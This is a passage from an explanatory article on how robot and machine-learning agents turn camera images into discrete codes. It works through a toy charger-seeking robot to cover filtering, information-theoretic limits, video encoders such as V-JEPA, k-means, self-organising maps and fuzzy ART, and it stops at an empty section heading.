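# How learning agents assign meaning to discretised sensory codes

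## How a camera image becomes a code

In robotics and machine learning, an agent is a system that takes in sensory input and chooses actions. A camera delivers far more numbers than most agents can use directly, so many agents have an encoder between the camera and the part that chooses actions. The encoder maps each image to a code from a small, finite set. The set of all codes it can produce is its codebook. The subject covers how an encoder makes these codes and what it discards, as well as how a code like 0110, which is only a pattern, comes to stand for something in the world.

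A simple example is a robot whose camera takes grey images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which takes 8 bits to store, so a frame takes 64 × 8 = 512 bits. The robot has to find its charger, which is marked with a bright vertical bar that appears about two pixels wide in the image. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Its encoder reduces each frame to one of 16 codes, or 4 bits, and the rest of the robot receives only this code from the camera.

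### From light to action

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot as running a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each movement changes what the sensors pick up next. The encoder belongs to the seeing part. In the small robot, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. Sensing: the camera produces a frame, which one can write as a function I(x, y) that gives the brightness of the pixel at column x and row y.
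2. Filtering: a spatial filter computes a new value for each pixel from the pixels around it, here a weighted sum. With positive weights in the middle column and negative ones on either side, the output is large wherever a bright vertical line stands against a darker background.
3. Categorising: the encoder divides the filtered image into four vertical strips, each two columns wide, and tests for each strip whether the strongest filter output exceeds a threshold.
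4. Code: the four yes/no results, from left to right, form a bit string. A bar on columns 4 and 5 touches the second and third strips and gives 0110. A bar on columns 3 and 4 gives 0100, and a blank wall gives 0000.
5. Use: a policy (a rule for choosing actions) takes the code and picks a movement, or a world model (a learned model of what comes next) takes the code and a possible movement and predicts the following code.

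Four threshold tests are only one way to do the categorising. The encoder could also store 16 typical images and choose the nearest.

The last stage now needs only small tables. The robot's whole policy fits in a table with 16 rows, one per code, and 3 columns, one per action, and its world model fits in a table of 16 × 3 × 16 = 768 probabilities. *Autonomous Acquisition of the Meaning of Sensory States Through Sensory-Invariance Driven Action* (Choe and Bhamidipati, 2004) describes a simulated agent of about this size. It had a 9 × 9 pixel window, four filters for lines at different angles and eight directions of movement, so a 4 × 8 table held everything it learned.

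Larger systems have the same basic structure. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025), a neural network turns the observation into a list of continuous numbers, and a rounding step replaces the list with the nearest code. Separate networks then take the code as input to predict the next code, the reward and the long-run value, and to propose an action. Using codes is a design choice, though. TD-MPC2 keeps its internal state continuous, and it was one of the strongest earlier agents on the simulated walking and grasping tasks that Scannell and colleagues use. They describe their own agent as competitive with it.

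Reinforcement learning is a common way to fill the robot's policy table without a programmer writing every entry. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay after the first. If docking earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and γ is 0.9, then docking on the third step from now gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value of an action in a state as the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards.

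The small robot uses the code in place of a state, which Gammelli and colleagues define as containing everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The code 0000 lacks some of this information. It covers both a charger just outside the left edge of the image and one just outside the right edge, and the policy table has a single row for both, which is called aliasing.

### Three ways to write the same code

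| Form | Bar straight ahead | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 6 | one number from 0 to 15 |
| One-hot vector | 0000001000000000 | 16 entries, one of them 1 |
| Bit string | 0110 | 4 entries |

The index 6 is 0110 read as a binary number, but the numbering is arbitrary. An engineer could swap 6 and 11 in the encoder and in every table that uses its output, and the robot would move exactly as before.

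The index causes problems when a later stage does arithmetic on it. A neural network that receives it as an ordinary number will tend to treat codes 7 and 8 as nearly the same, although 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, which differ in all four strips. Scannell and colleagues give the example of three categories labelled 1, 2 and 3, where the first ends up closer to the second than to the third whether or not that is true of the things themselves. One-hot vectors remove this false ordering, since any two of them are the same distance apart, √2, but they also remove true orderings. In the robot, 0100 and 0110 are neighbours because a small turn changes one into the other. Their bit strings reflect this by differing in only one place, but only because each bit has its own strip of the image; writing an arbitrary index in binary gives an equally arbitrary bit string.

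A fourth option is to give each code a short vector of numbers, so that codes can be near or far from each other along several dimensions. Scannell and colleagues found that this worked better than one-hot vectors or indices for controlling simulated bodies. However, in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) found that world models were far more accurate when they used one-hot vectors than when they used the codes' learned vectors. Both forms came from the same trained encoder and contained identical information.

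The two findings may well be compatible. Meyer and colleagues worked in small grid worlds, where a position is a cell and a door is open or shut, while the joint angles of a walking body vary smoothly and their order is worth keeping. But the task is only one possible explanation, because the set-ups also differ in how the vectors arise (learned in one case, a fixed grid in the other) and in how the world model learns to predict them. Whatever the explanation, the choice of notation affects how easily an agent learns, even when the information in the code stays the same.

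### Why compress at all

The plainest reason to use codes is to save memory. A log of a million raw frames from the toy robot takes 64 megabytes, while the same log in codes takes half a megabyte. Compression this severe can still preserve much of the useful structure. Meyer and colleagues cite an encoder that captured the placement of walls in a simulated 3D environment with as few as 27 bits.

Planning benefits even more from a small set of codes. Dynamic programming, the standard exact method for planning, works backwards from the end of the task and computes the lowest remaining cost for every state at every time step. In the worked example of Gammelli and colleagues, a map of eight places, it finds the lowest-cost route from every place, not only from the start. The robot's camera can produce 2^512 different frames, about 10^154, which is too many for any computer to loop over. With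 16 codes, 3 actions and 20 time steps, the loop has only 960 entries. Gammelli and colleagues warn that dividing a large space into finitely many states can make the method runnable, but the work still grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. For example, an encoder with 40 yes/no tests would give about a trillion codes.

Codes also let an agent generalise, applying what it learned from one experience to similar ones. If the robot once reached its charger by driving forward on 0110, the lesson applies at once to every other frame with that code, even if dozens of irrelevant pixel values differ. Meyer and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice in their grid worlds. World models built on discrete codes predicted rare events, such as picking up a key, better than models built on continuous representations. The advantage disappeared once the world model was large enough, which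 suggests that codes help mainly when the world is too big for the agent's capacity.

Discrete codes had mixed effects on policy learning. When the encoder and the policy learned together from scratch, the agent with discrete codes did worst of the three agents that had a separately trained encoder, because its encoder took longer to learn. When the encoder was already trained, the agent needed roughly a half to a third as many policy updates as the agent with an ordinary continuous encoder. It also did best when the experimenters rearranged one of the grid worlds every 40,000 steps, with an average reward of 674 per layout against 382 for the ordinary continuous encoder. But a continuous encoder whose outputs were mostly zeros reached 574, so much of the gain seems to come from sparseness rather than discreteness.

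### How much a code can carry

Information theory gives units for this. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, treat information as a reduction of uncertainty: an observation that rules out half of the probability yields one bit. The entropy of a code C is the average information in learning which code occurred,

H(C) = Σ p(c) log₂ (1/p(c)),

where the sum runs over all codes c and p(c) is how often each occurs. Suppose the robot faces a blank wall half of the time, which gives 0000, and spreads the rest of its time evenly over eight other codes, each with probability 1/16. Then H(C) = ½ × 1 + 8 × 1/16 × 4 = 2.5 bits. The code still occupies four binary digits. Pinkard and Waller compare a binary digit to a bottle, which may be only half full. (The 512 bits of a frame are also a bottle size. Neighbouring pixels in real scenes resemble each other, so a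 typical frame contains a good deal less.)

Entropy measures how varied the codes are and leaves open whether they have anything to do with chargers. For that one needs a world feature F, a property of the environment, here whether the charger is in view. Suppose an experimenter records 800 frames in a room that also has a sunlit door frame. The door frame is one pixel wide in the image, so it can produce 0100 but never 0110. Only three codes turn up:

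| Code | Frames | Charger in view | Uncertainty left about the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 300 | 300 | 0 bits |
| 0000 | 300 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0100 | 200 | 100 | 1 bit |

The charger is in view in 400 of the 800 frames, so the uncertainty H(F) is 1 bit before the code is known. Conditional entropy, H(F|C), is the average uncertainty that remains once the code is known, which is 600/800 × 0 + 200/800 × 1 = 0.25 bits. Mutual information is the difference, I(F;C) = H(F) − H(F|C) = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits. It can range from 0 bits, for a code unrelated to the charger, to 1 bit, for a code that always identifies whether the charger is in view.

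A single code from a codebook of K codes can carry at most log₂ K bits about anything. This is because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and the entropy of a code is largest, at log₂ K, when all K codes are equally common. The robot has 16 codes, so each carries at most 4 bits on average. If the charger could be in any of 32 equally likely places, finding it would take 5 bits, and a single code would leave at least 1 bit of uncertainty on average. Better filters cannot raise this limit, but a larger codebook or a memory of several codes in a row can provide more information.

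### What an observer can say, and what the agent can learn

The 800-frame table depends on an outside observer who can see both the codes and the room. To work out what each code stands for, the observer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of a feature given a code. The code 0100 occurs in a quarter of the frames with the charger, the charger is in view half of the time, and 0100 makes up a quarter of all frames, so the probability of a charger given 0100 is 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.5. A code tracks a feature in a stated set of environments if knowing the code lets one predict the feature well there.

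The code 0110 guarantees a charger only in the stated environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains that one part of the world carries information about another only where the world behaves regularly, and that to infer fire from smoke, one must also be aware that the two go together. If someone puts a lamp that appears two pixels wide in the robot's room, 0110 no longer guarantees a charger, although nothing inside the robot has changed.

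An observer can record whether the charger is present alongside each code, but the agent has only the codes. Choe and Bhamidipati ask the reader to imagine sitting inside their simulated agent, watching four sensors switch on and off. Someone inside couldn't use Bayes' theorem to infer the scene, because they would need to know how often each scene produces each signal, and they can't see the scenes. They couldn't even tell whether the signals came from vision, sound or touch.

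Choe and Bhamidipati argue that only the first stage of processing has the raw pixels, and each later stage receives a more heavily encoded version. This answers a possible objection that an agent might work out a good deal about its surroundings from a rich grid of raw pixels alone. The robot's policy is in the same position as a later stage, because it receives 4 bits and no picture. It therefore faces a form of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be about things and not merely about other symbols.

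The agent's history of codes, actions and rewards contains regularities. For example, turning left when the code is 0100 tends to produce 0110, and driving forward when the code is 0110 tends to end in reward. These relations stay the same however the codes are renamed, so the agent might be able to learn them without outside help. To do so, it must know which movement it has just made, an assumption that Choe and Bhamidipati acknowledge in their own model.

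An observer and the agent may interpret the same code differently. Suppose the charger and the door frame right beside it both produce 0100. The observer will call 0100 a poor code for the charger because it is correct only half of the time. But turning left is the correct response in both cases, so the robot can dock reliably without telling the two apart.

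## Spatial filtering before categories are formed

The small robot's filter replaces every pixel with a comparison between that pixel and its neighbours, and the threshold tests use only these comparisons. Larger agents use bigger filters and often learn them from data, but the filtering always limits what the codes can represent.

### Convolution

Convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. For a row of six pixels, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, and the filter (−1, 2, −1), the output at the second pixel is −10 + 20 − 10 = 0. At the third it is −10 + 20 − 50 = −40, at the fourth −10 + 100 − 50 = 40, and at the fifth 0 again.

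Adding 100 to every pixel does not change the output of a filter with weights −1, 2 and −1. The weights sum to zero, so the extra brightness contributes −100 + 200 − 100 = 0 at each position. The filter therefore preserves edges but discards absolute brightness. It also removes uniform gradients. Pixel values of 10, 20 and 30 give −10 + 40 − 30 = 0, so a shadow that deepens steadily across a wall produces no output.

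For a whole image I(x, y) and a filter with weights w(i, j), the output is

O(x, y) = Σ w(i, j) I(x + i, y + j),

where the sum runs over all positions in the filter. (Strictly speaking, convolution flips the filter first, which makes no difference to a symmetric one.) The robot applies (−1, 2, −1) to each of its eight rows. A bar two pixels wide and 40 units brighter than the wall gives 40 on both of its columns and −40 just outside them, so a threshold of 30 picks out the bar.

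Pixels at the border lack a neighbour. Many programs fill the gap with a zero, which makes the output depend on absolute brightness again. A blank wall of brightness 100 would give 200 − 100 = 100 at both ends of every row, and the robot would report 1001, as if there were a bar on each side. Its encoder fills the gap with a copy of the border pixel instead, so the blank wall gives 0.

### Centre-surround and oriented filters

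Two classic filters are also rough descriptions of cells in the visual systems of mammals. The centre-surround filter, which resembles cells in the retina, is a difference of two Gaussians (bell-shaped weightings):

D(x, y) = (1/2πσ₁²) exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ₁²) − (1/2πσ₂²) exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ₂²), with σ₁ < σ₂.

The first term averages brightness over a small centre and the second over a wider surround. The weights in each term sum to 1, so the weights in their difference sum to 0. The output is largest for a bright spot about the size of the centre, and edges and lines also produce some output. Uniform areas and even gradients produce none, and texture much finer than the centre averages out. The weights depend only on distance from the middle, so a line through the middle gives the same output at any angle, and finding the angle requires outputs from several positions.

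The Gabor filter, which resembles cells in the primary visual cortex, is sensitive to angle:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + a²y′²)/2σ²) cos(2πx′/λ + φ), with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades away from its centre. The angle θ turns the stripes, λ is the width of one light-dark cycle, σ sets the size of the patch and *a* sets how elongated it is. With φ = 0, a bright stripe runs through the middle and the filter responds to bright lines. With φ = 90°, it responds to edges. Lines at right angles to the stripes and patterns much coarser or finer than λ produce almost no output. The weights of a φ = 0 filter don't sum exactly to zero, so its output depends slightly on absolute brightness unless an engineer subtracts the average weight from each one. The robot's weights (−1, 2, −1) form a very crude Gabor filter with θ = 0.

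Oriented filters can be much stricter than this. In *Learning the Meaning of Neural Spikes Through Sensory-Invariance Driven Action*, Choe and Bhamidipati compared their simulated agent's whole window with each of its four patterns and registered an orientation only on an exact match, so a line at 30° would have given the agent no signal.

### Pooling and position

After filtering, the robot keeps only the largest output in each strip, which is called max pooling. Average pooling takes the mean instead. Both are usually combined with downsampling, which reduces the number of positions, here from 64 to 4.

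Each strip spans the full height of the frame, so pooling discards vertical position completely. How much horizontal position it discards depends on the object's width. The door frame, one pixel wide, can stand in eight columns but produces only four codes, because a shift within a strip doesn't change the code. The charger's bar, two pixels wide, can straddle two strips, so each of its seven possible positions produces a different code: 1000, 1100, 0100, 0110, 0010, 0011 and 0001.

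Average pooling can erase an edge that the filter detected. If −40 and 40 fall into the same block, their mean is 0. Encoders often avoid this by setting negative outputs to zero before pooling. Downsampling without pooling is riskier. Keeping every second pixel of 10, 10, 50, 10, 10, 10 gives 10, 50, 10 when starting from the first pixel, but 10, 10, 10 when starting from the second. Engineers therefore tend to blur an image before they shrink it.

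### Why these filters and not others

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a camera that transmits every raw value sends mostly redundant information. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that early sensory processing recodes its input to reduce this redundancy, an idea now known as efficient coding. A simple filter that does this is (−1, 2, −1). Its output is twice the difference between a pixel and the average of its two neighbours, which is twice the error of guessing the pixel from that average.

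Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked the idea out mathematically in the early 1990s. An image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, and in natural images the amplitude of a wave falls roughly as 1/f, where f is its spatial frequency (cycles per unit of distance). Amplifying each wave in proportion to f, which is called whitening, makes them all equally strong and leaves the filter's outputs at different positions uncorrelated. Full whitening would also amplify sensor noise, most of all in the finest waves, so Atick and Redlich combined it with a filter that suppresses the finest detail. The combined filter has a centre-surround shape. Their theory also predicts that the surround should weaken in dim light, when averaging away noise matters more than removing redundancy, as it does in retinal cells.

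Whitening doesn't explain orientation, though. It removes correlations between pairs of outputs, and infinitely many sets of filters do this equally well. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) added a preference for sparse codes, in which only a few units are active for any given image. They described each patch of an image as a sum of patterns Bᵢ with strengths sᵢ, and minimised

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ sᵢ Bᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σ S(sᵢ).

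The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty, for example S(s) = log(1 + s²), which is lower for a few large strengths than for many moderate ones, and β sets its weight. The procedure alternated between finding the best strengths for each patch and adjusting the patterns to reduce the remaining error. Training on 16 × 16 patches from photographs of natural scenes produced patterns that were small, oriented and tuned to a narrow range of widths, much like Gabor filters, although the objective includes no description of lines or edges.

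This is good evidence that oriented filters suit natural images, but weaker evidence that they suit a particular agent, because the objective doesn't include a task. Barlow wrote in 2001 that his original hypothesis had overemphasised compression.

### Filters that a network learns

Training adjusts the weights of a convolutional layer to reduce some error. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a colour image has 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 weights. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, so each output of a second 3 × 3 layer depends on a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton found many oriented filters, as well as filters for patches of colour, in the first layer of the image classifier they trained in 2012. Learned weights needn't sum to zero, so a network can keep information about absolute brightness if that helps with its training task.

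Vision transformers, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, first cut the image into patches of, say, 16 × 16 pixels and multiply each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, called a patch embedding. This amounts to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. A colour patch contains 768 numbers, so a vector of 768 entries can in principle hold all of them. Later layers mix information between patches, and the training objective largely determines what they keep.

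Meta's V-JEPA encoders learn by filling in hidden parts of a video. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first version, and Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, scaled it up to more than a million hours of video and a billion parameters. One training step works as follows:

1. The system cuts a clip into blocks of 2 frames × 16 × 16 pixels and hides some of them.
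2. The encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts a vector for each hidden block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's own, processes the whole clip and supplies the target vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the sum of absolute differences between predictions and targets.

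An encoder that gave the same vector for everything would make prediction trivial. The averaged copy, which is not corrected directly by the error, is meant to prevent this. Because the system never has to reproduce pixels, it can skip details it cannot predict. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the visible frames may come from after the hidden part as well as before it, so the task is not forecasting.

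The objective turned out to have a side effect. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, the latest successor, found that V-JEPA 2's vectors gave only a noisy picture of what was where in an image. Their explanation is that the error covers only hidden blocks, so the vectors for visible blocks have no need to describe their own location and can carry general information about the clip instead. They extended the error to visible blocks, with more weight on those near a hidden one, and later applied it at several depths of the encoder. They tested the frozen encoder with probes, small models trained to read a feature from its vectors:

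| Encoder | Labelling regions (overlap, %) | Depth (error) | Recognising actions (%) | Recognising objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 recipe, 300 million parameters | 22.2 | 0.682 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| with error on visible blocks | 33.8 | 0.474 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| and at several depths | 38.6 | 0.463 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
| Final V-JEPA 2.1, 2 billion parameters | 47.9 | 0.307 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

The change in the second row made local detail readable but lowered scores on both recognition tasks by about ten points. A further change recovered most of that loss, although the last row also reflects more data, a larger network and higher resolution. Some trade-offs seem to remain. *RoboJEPA* (2026) lists a score of 58.8% for V-JEPA 2.1 on a test of intuitive physics, against 66.0% for V-JEPA 2, although the models differ in size and training. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) finds that encoders of this family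 generally represent three-dimensional shape less well than encoders trained to give matching outputs for altered versions of an image.

*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) applied that second approach to video. It trains one encoder to give similar summary vectors to a clip and to several crops of it with altered colours or lighting. Another loss term keeps the vectors of different clips spread out. With equal compute, it scored 7.6 points higher on object recognition than the strongest earlier video method. This training makes the summary vector less sensitive to the alterations, somewhat as filter weights that sum to zero cancel uniform brightness by construction. The vectors for individual patches are not directly trained this way and may well retain brightness.

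It's easy to overstate what these encoders lose. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on driving, counts it as an advantage that an encoder trained this way can ignore shadows and weather, but that doesn't mean the encoder has removed them. *HiVE-VQA* (2026) used V-JEPA 2.1 to judge the technical quality of videos, which depends on low-level detail. The resulting rankings agreed better with the reference scores than those produced with two other encoders of the same size. A low probe score may only mean that a feature is hard to read out. The vectors are still continuous at this stage, and turning them into codes takes another step, such as the eight-entry codebook that Liu attached to V-JEPA 2 in *Probing the Latent World* (2026).

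### Features that no later stage can recover

SigLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, processes video one frame at a time. Averaging its vectors over a clip gives exactly the same result whether the clip plays forwards or backwards, so no later stage can recover the direction from the average. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, for SigLIP on such averages, and up to 74.3% for a V-JEPA encoder, whose vectors already mix information across frames.

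The robot has the same problem with light. A blank wall gives 0000 whether its brightness is 30 or 200, and a bar 40 units brighter than the wall gives 0110 in both cases. Dimming a real lamp scales brightness down more than it subtracts a fixed amount, so the filter's outputs shrink as a room gets darker. If the wall is at 100 and the bar at 180, the output is 80. At half the light the output is 40 and the code is still 0110. At a quarter it is 20, below the threshold of 30, and the code becomes 0000. A blank wall in full light also gives 0000, so the robot has no code that means "dark".

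No policy, world model or teacher that works only from these codes can recover the missing distinction, because processing a signal never adds information about its source (the data-processing inequality). A code could still predict the lighting indirectly, for example if the lights were on only in the charger's room. To get a dependable signal, an engineer would have to change the encoder, for instance by averaging all 64 pixels and adding a fifth yes/no test on the result, which would increase the codebook from 16 codes to 32.

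## Competitive categorisation

The small robot's threshold tests fix in advance which frames share a code. In competitive categorisation, the encoder learns the groups from the frames it receives, without category labels. It stores one prototype per code, compares each input with all the prototypes and adjusts the one that matches best.

To use this method, the robot records the strongest filter output in each strip as a number instead of applying a threshold. A charger bar straight ahead that is 40 units brighter than the wall then gives (0, 40, 40, 0), and the same bar on columns 3 and 4 gives (0, 40, 0, 0). The filter responds twice as strongly to the door frame because the frame is only one pixel wide, so a frame 40 units brighter than the wall gives (0, 80, 0, 0) in the same strip. The threshold tests gave 0100 for both the door frame and the bar on columns 3 and 4, but their vectors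 differ.

### Winner-take-all learning

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Start: the designer chooses a number of codes, K, and the encoder places K prototypes, for instance on K randomly chosen inputs.
2. Compare: for each new input x, the encoder computes the squared distance ‖x − wⱼ‖² to every prototype wⱼ.
3. Choose: the nearest prototype wins, and its index J is the code.
4. Learn: the encoder moves the winner a fraction η (the learning rate) of the way towards the input, w_J ← w_J + η(x − w_J). The other prototypes stay where they are.

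Suppose the robot has the prototypes (0, 30, 30, 0) and (0, 50, 0, 0) and receives (0, 40, 40, 0). The squared distances are 200 and 1,700, so the first prototype wins. With η = 0.1, it moves to (0, 31, 31, 0). If every prototype moved equally towards every input, they would all drift to the average input, and the robot could not use the codes to tell inputs apart.

This is an online form of k-means, a standard clustering method that chooses K prototypes to minimise the total squared distance between the inputs and their nearest prototypes. For a single input, half the squared distance is ½‖x − w_J‖². Its gradient with respect to w_J is −(x − w_J), so the learning step moves the winner in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If η is 1/n, where n counts the inputs that the prototype has won so far, the prototype is exactly the average of those inputs. For example, a prototype that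 wins the values 30, 40 and 50 goes from 30 to 35 to 40. Batch k-means stores all the inputs and alternates between assigning them to prototypes and recomputing the averages. The online version can't reassign an old input after the prototypes have moved.

Agents in a changing world often use a constant η instead. At η = 0.1, everything a prototype learned before its last 22 wins has a combined weight of less than 10%. The prototype can therefore follow slow changes, such as fading light. However, the meaning of its code also changes, while the policy table keeps the same row for that code.

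The algorithm groups inputs by how close their numbers are, which can give surprising categories. For example, there are 16 possible images of 8 × 8 pixels in which one full row or column is bright (1) and the rest is dark (0). Two different vertical lines have no bright pixels in common, so their squared distance is 16, while a vertical and a horizontal line cross at one pixel and are only 14 apart. With two prototypes, sorting the images by orientation leaves a total squared error of 112. Putting four vertical and four horizontal lines in each category leaves 104, so the error that k-means minimises is lower for a code that carries no information about orientation. An encoder could avoid this by first pooling the outputs of a vertical and a horizontal filter over the whole image, because all the vertical lines would then give similar numbers.

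### Prototypes that never win

A prototype that starts far from every input never wins, so it never moves. If only 9 of the robot's 16 prototypes ever win, a code can carry at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits instead of 4. Starting the prototypes on real inputs makes such dead prototypes less likely but doesn't rule them out, especially if the inputs change later. There are several other cures:

- Leaky learning moves the losers too, but at a much lower rate, perhaps a tenth of the winner's. Dead prototypes slowly approach the inputs until they start to win.
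- A "conscience" handicaps frequent winners. The encoder adds a penalty to each distance that grows with how often the prototype has won recently.
- Reseeding moves a dead prototype onto a recent input, preferably one that the existing prototypes represent badly.

A strong conscience pushes the encoder to use all its codes equally often, which maximises their entropy but may not help the agent. The robot faces a blank wall half of the time, so equal use of 16 codes would assign eight to the wall and leave eight for everything else. Sensor noise alone would determine which of the wall's eight codes appeared.

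### Self-organising maps

Winner-take-all learning leaves the numbering of the codes arbitrary. In 1982 Teuvo Kohonen described an algorithm, the self-organising map, that gives the numbering some meaning. It arranges the prototypes on a line or a flat grid and lets the winner's neighbours learn as well:

wⱼ ← wⱼ + η h(j, J)(x − wⱼ), with h(j, J) = exp(−d(j, J)²/2σ²).

Here d(j, J) is the number of steps between prototype j and the winner J on the line or grid, whatever their current weights, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Each prototype moves a fraction of its distance to the input. With σ = 1, that fraction is 61% of the winner's for the winner's immediate neighbours and 14% for prototypes two steps away. Training usually starts with a wide neighbourhood, which puts the prototypes in rough order, and then narrows it so that each can specialise.

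In the robot, the seven positions of the charger's bar suit a line of seven prototypes. Vectors for neighbouring positions, such as (0, 40, 0, 0) and (0, 40, 40, 0), are 40 apart, and vectors for any other two positions are at least 56 apart. A well-trained map would therefore tend to number the positions in order across the image. A small turn would then change the index by one, so a later stage could make good use of the index as an ordinary number, which would remove much of the problem with index codes.

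The direction of the map's ordering is arbitrary, and the map can form with a twist if the neighbourhood shrinks too fast. If the inputs vary in more ways than the grid has dimensions, the map has to fold, and some similar inputs end up with distant codes. The pull from neighbours can also leave a prototype between two groups of inputs, representing neither.

### Adaptive resonance theory

All the methods so far can overwrite what they have learned. Suppose the robot's prototype for a charger straight ahead is (0, 40, 40, 0), and the robot moves to a building where a bright window often gives (0, 80, 80, 0). The charger prototype is the nearest, so it wins, and after 22 wins at η = 0.1 it has moved to about (0, 76, 76, 0). When the robot returns, the code for a charger straight ahead is about 51 away from its own prototype but only 40 away from (0, 40, 0, 0), the prototype for a charger further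 left. The robot therefore turns left when it should drive forward. A learning rate near zero would prevent this, but the robot could not then learn anything new.

*A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes a conflict between stability, which means preserving existing categories, and plasticity, which means learning new ones. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg proposed adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 as a theory of how brains learn. To deal with this conflict, ART updates a category's prototype only if the input already matches it well enough. If no prototype matches, the system creates a new category and leaves the old ones unchanged.

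Grossberg and Gail Carpenter published a version for binary inputs, ART 1, in 1987. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991), in *Fuzzy ART*, extended it to inputs with any values between 0 and 1. They replaced the logical AND of two binary vectors with the smaller of the two values at each entry, written ∧. In the equations below, |v| is the sum of the entries of v. For each input, fuzzy ART does the following:

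1. Complement coding: the encoder appends to the d features of an input a their complements, x = (a, 1 − a). The total |x| is then always d.
2. Choice: each category gets a value Tⱼ = |x ∧ wⱼ| / (α + |wⱼ|), where α is a small positive constant. The category J with the highest value wins.
3. Vigilance test: the encoder computes the match M_J = |x ∧ w_J| / |x| and compares it with the vigilance ρ, a threshold between 0 and 1.
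4. Resonance: if M_J ≥ ρ, the winner learns by w_J ← (1 − β)w_J + β(x ∧ w_J), where β is the learning rate, and J is the code.
5. Reset and search: if M_J < ρ, the encoder switches off category J for this input and tests the category with the next highest choice value.
6. New category: if every existing category fails, an unused one takes the input. Its weights all start at 1, so with β = 1 its prototype becomes x itself.

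For example, complement coding turns the input (0.2, 0.9) into (0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1), which sums to 2. The example uses two categories and an α of 0.01.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype w | (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2) |
| x ∧ w | (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Choice value | 1.6/1.71 = 0.936 | 1.8/2.01 = 0.896 |
| Match | 1.6/2 = 0.8 | 1.8/2 = 0.9 |

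Category A wins the first competition but fails the test at a vigilance of 0.85, so the encoder resets it and tries B, which passes. With β = 1, B's prototype becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1). If the designer had raised the vigilance to 0.95 before this input arrived, B would also have failed and the input would have started a third category.

Each prototype w represents a box whose lower corner is the first half of w and whose upper corner is 1 minus the second half. Category B starts as the single point (0.3, 0.8) and grows into a box from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.9), just large enough to include the input. The size of a box, the sum of its side lengths, is d − |w|, and the vigilance test prevents it from exceeding d(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.85 and two features, the limit is 0.3. Category A has already reached this size and would have to grow to 0.4 to include the new input.

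Complement coding prevents categories from multiplying as their weights shrink. Because learning takes the smaller value at each entry, weights can only fall. Without the complements, a category that once saw a dark input would keep low weights forever. A prototype of (0.2, 0.2) matches a bright input of (0.9, 0.9) at only 0.4/1.8 = 0.22, so bright inputs would need new categories, whose weights would shrink in turn. Carpenter and colleagues also note that the first half of a prototype shows which features are consistently present in the category, and the second half shows which are consistently absent.

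The falling weights also make ART stable. Each weight can only decrease and cannot go below zero, so it must settle. Carpenter and colleagues report that with β = 1 and a finite set of inputs, learning stabilises after one presentation of each input. Under the same conditions, a winner-take-all encoder with a constant η would keep moving its prototypes. Some inputs can still change code during learning in ART. If an input lies in one box and a smaller box later grows to cover it as well, the choice function is higher for the smaller one and the input gets a new code.

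With fast learning, a single noisy frame can enlarge a box permanently. Carpenter and colleagues suggest setting β = 1 when a category is new and lowering it afterwards, so that the system learns a rare event at once but changes an existing prototype only after repeated evidence. Categories can also multiply, which Carpenter attributes to the combination of winner-take-all codes, fast learning and noisy training data. Her alternative, distributed ART, lets several categories be active at once and divides the learning among them according to their activation. The code is then no longer a single index, so a table with one row per code is not enough.

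### What the designer decides

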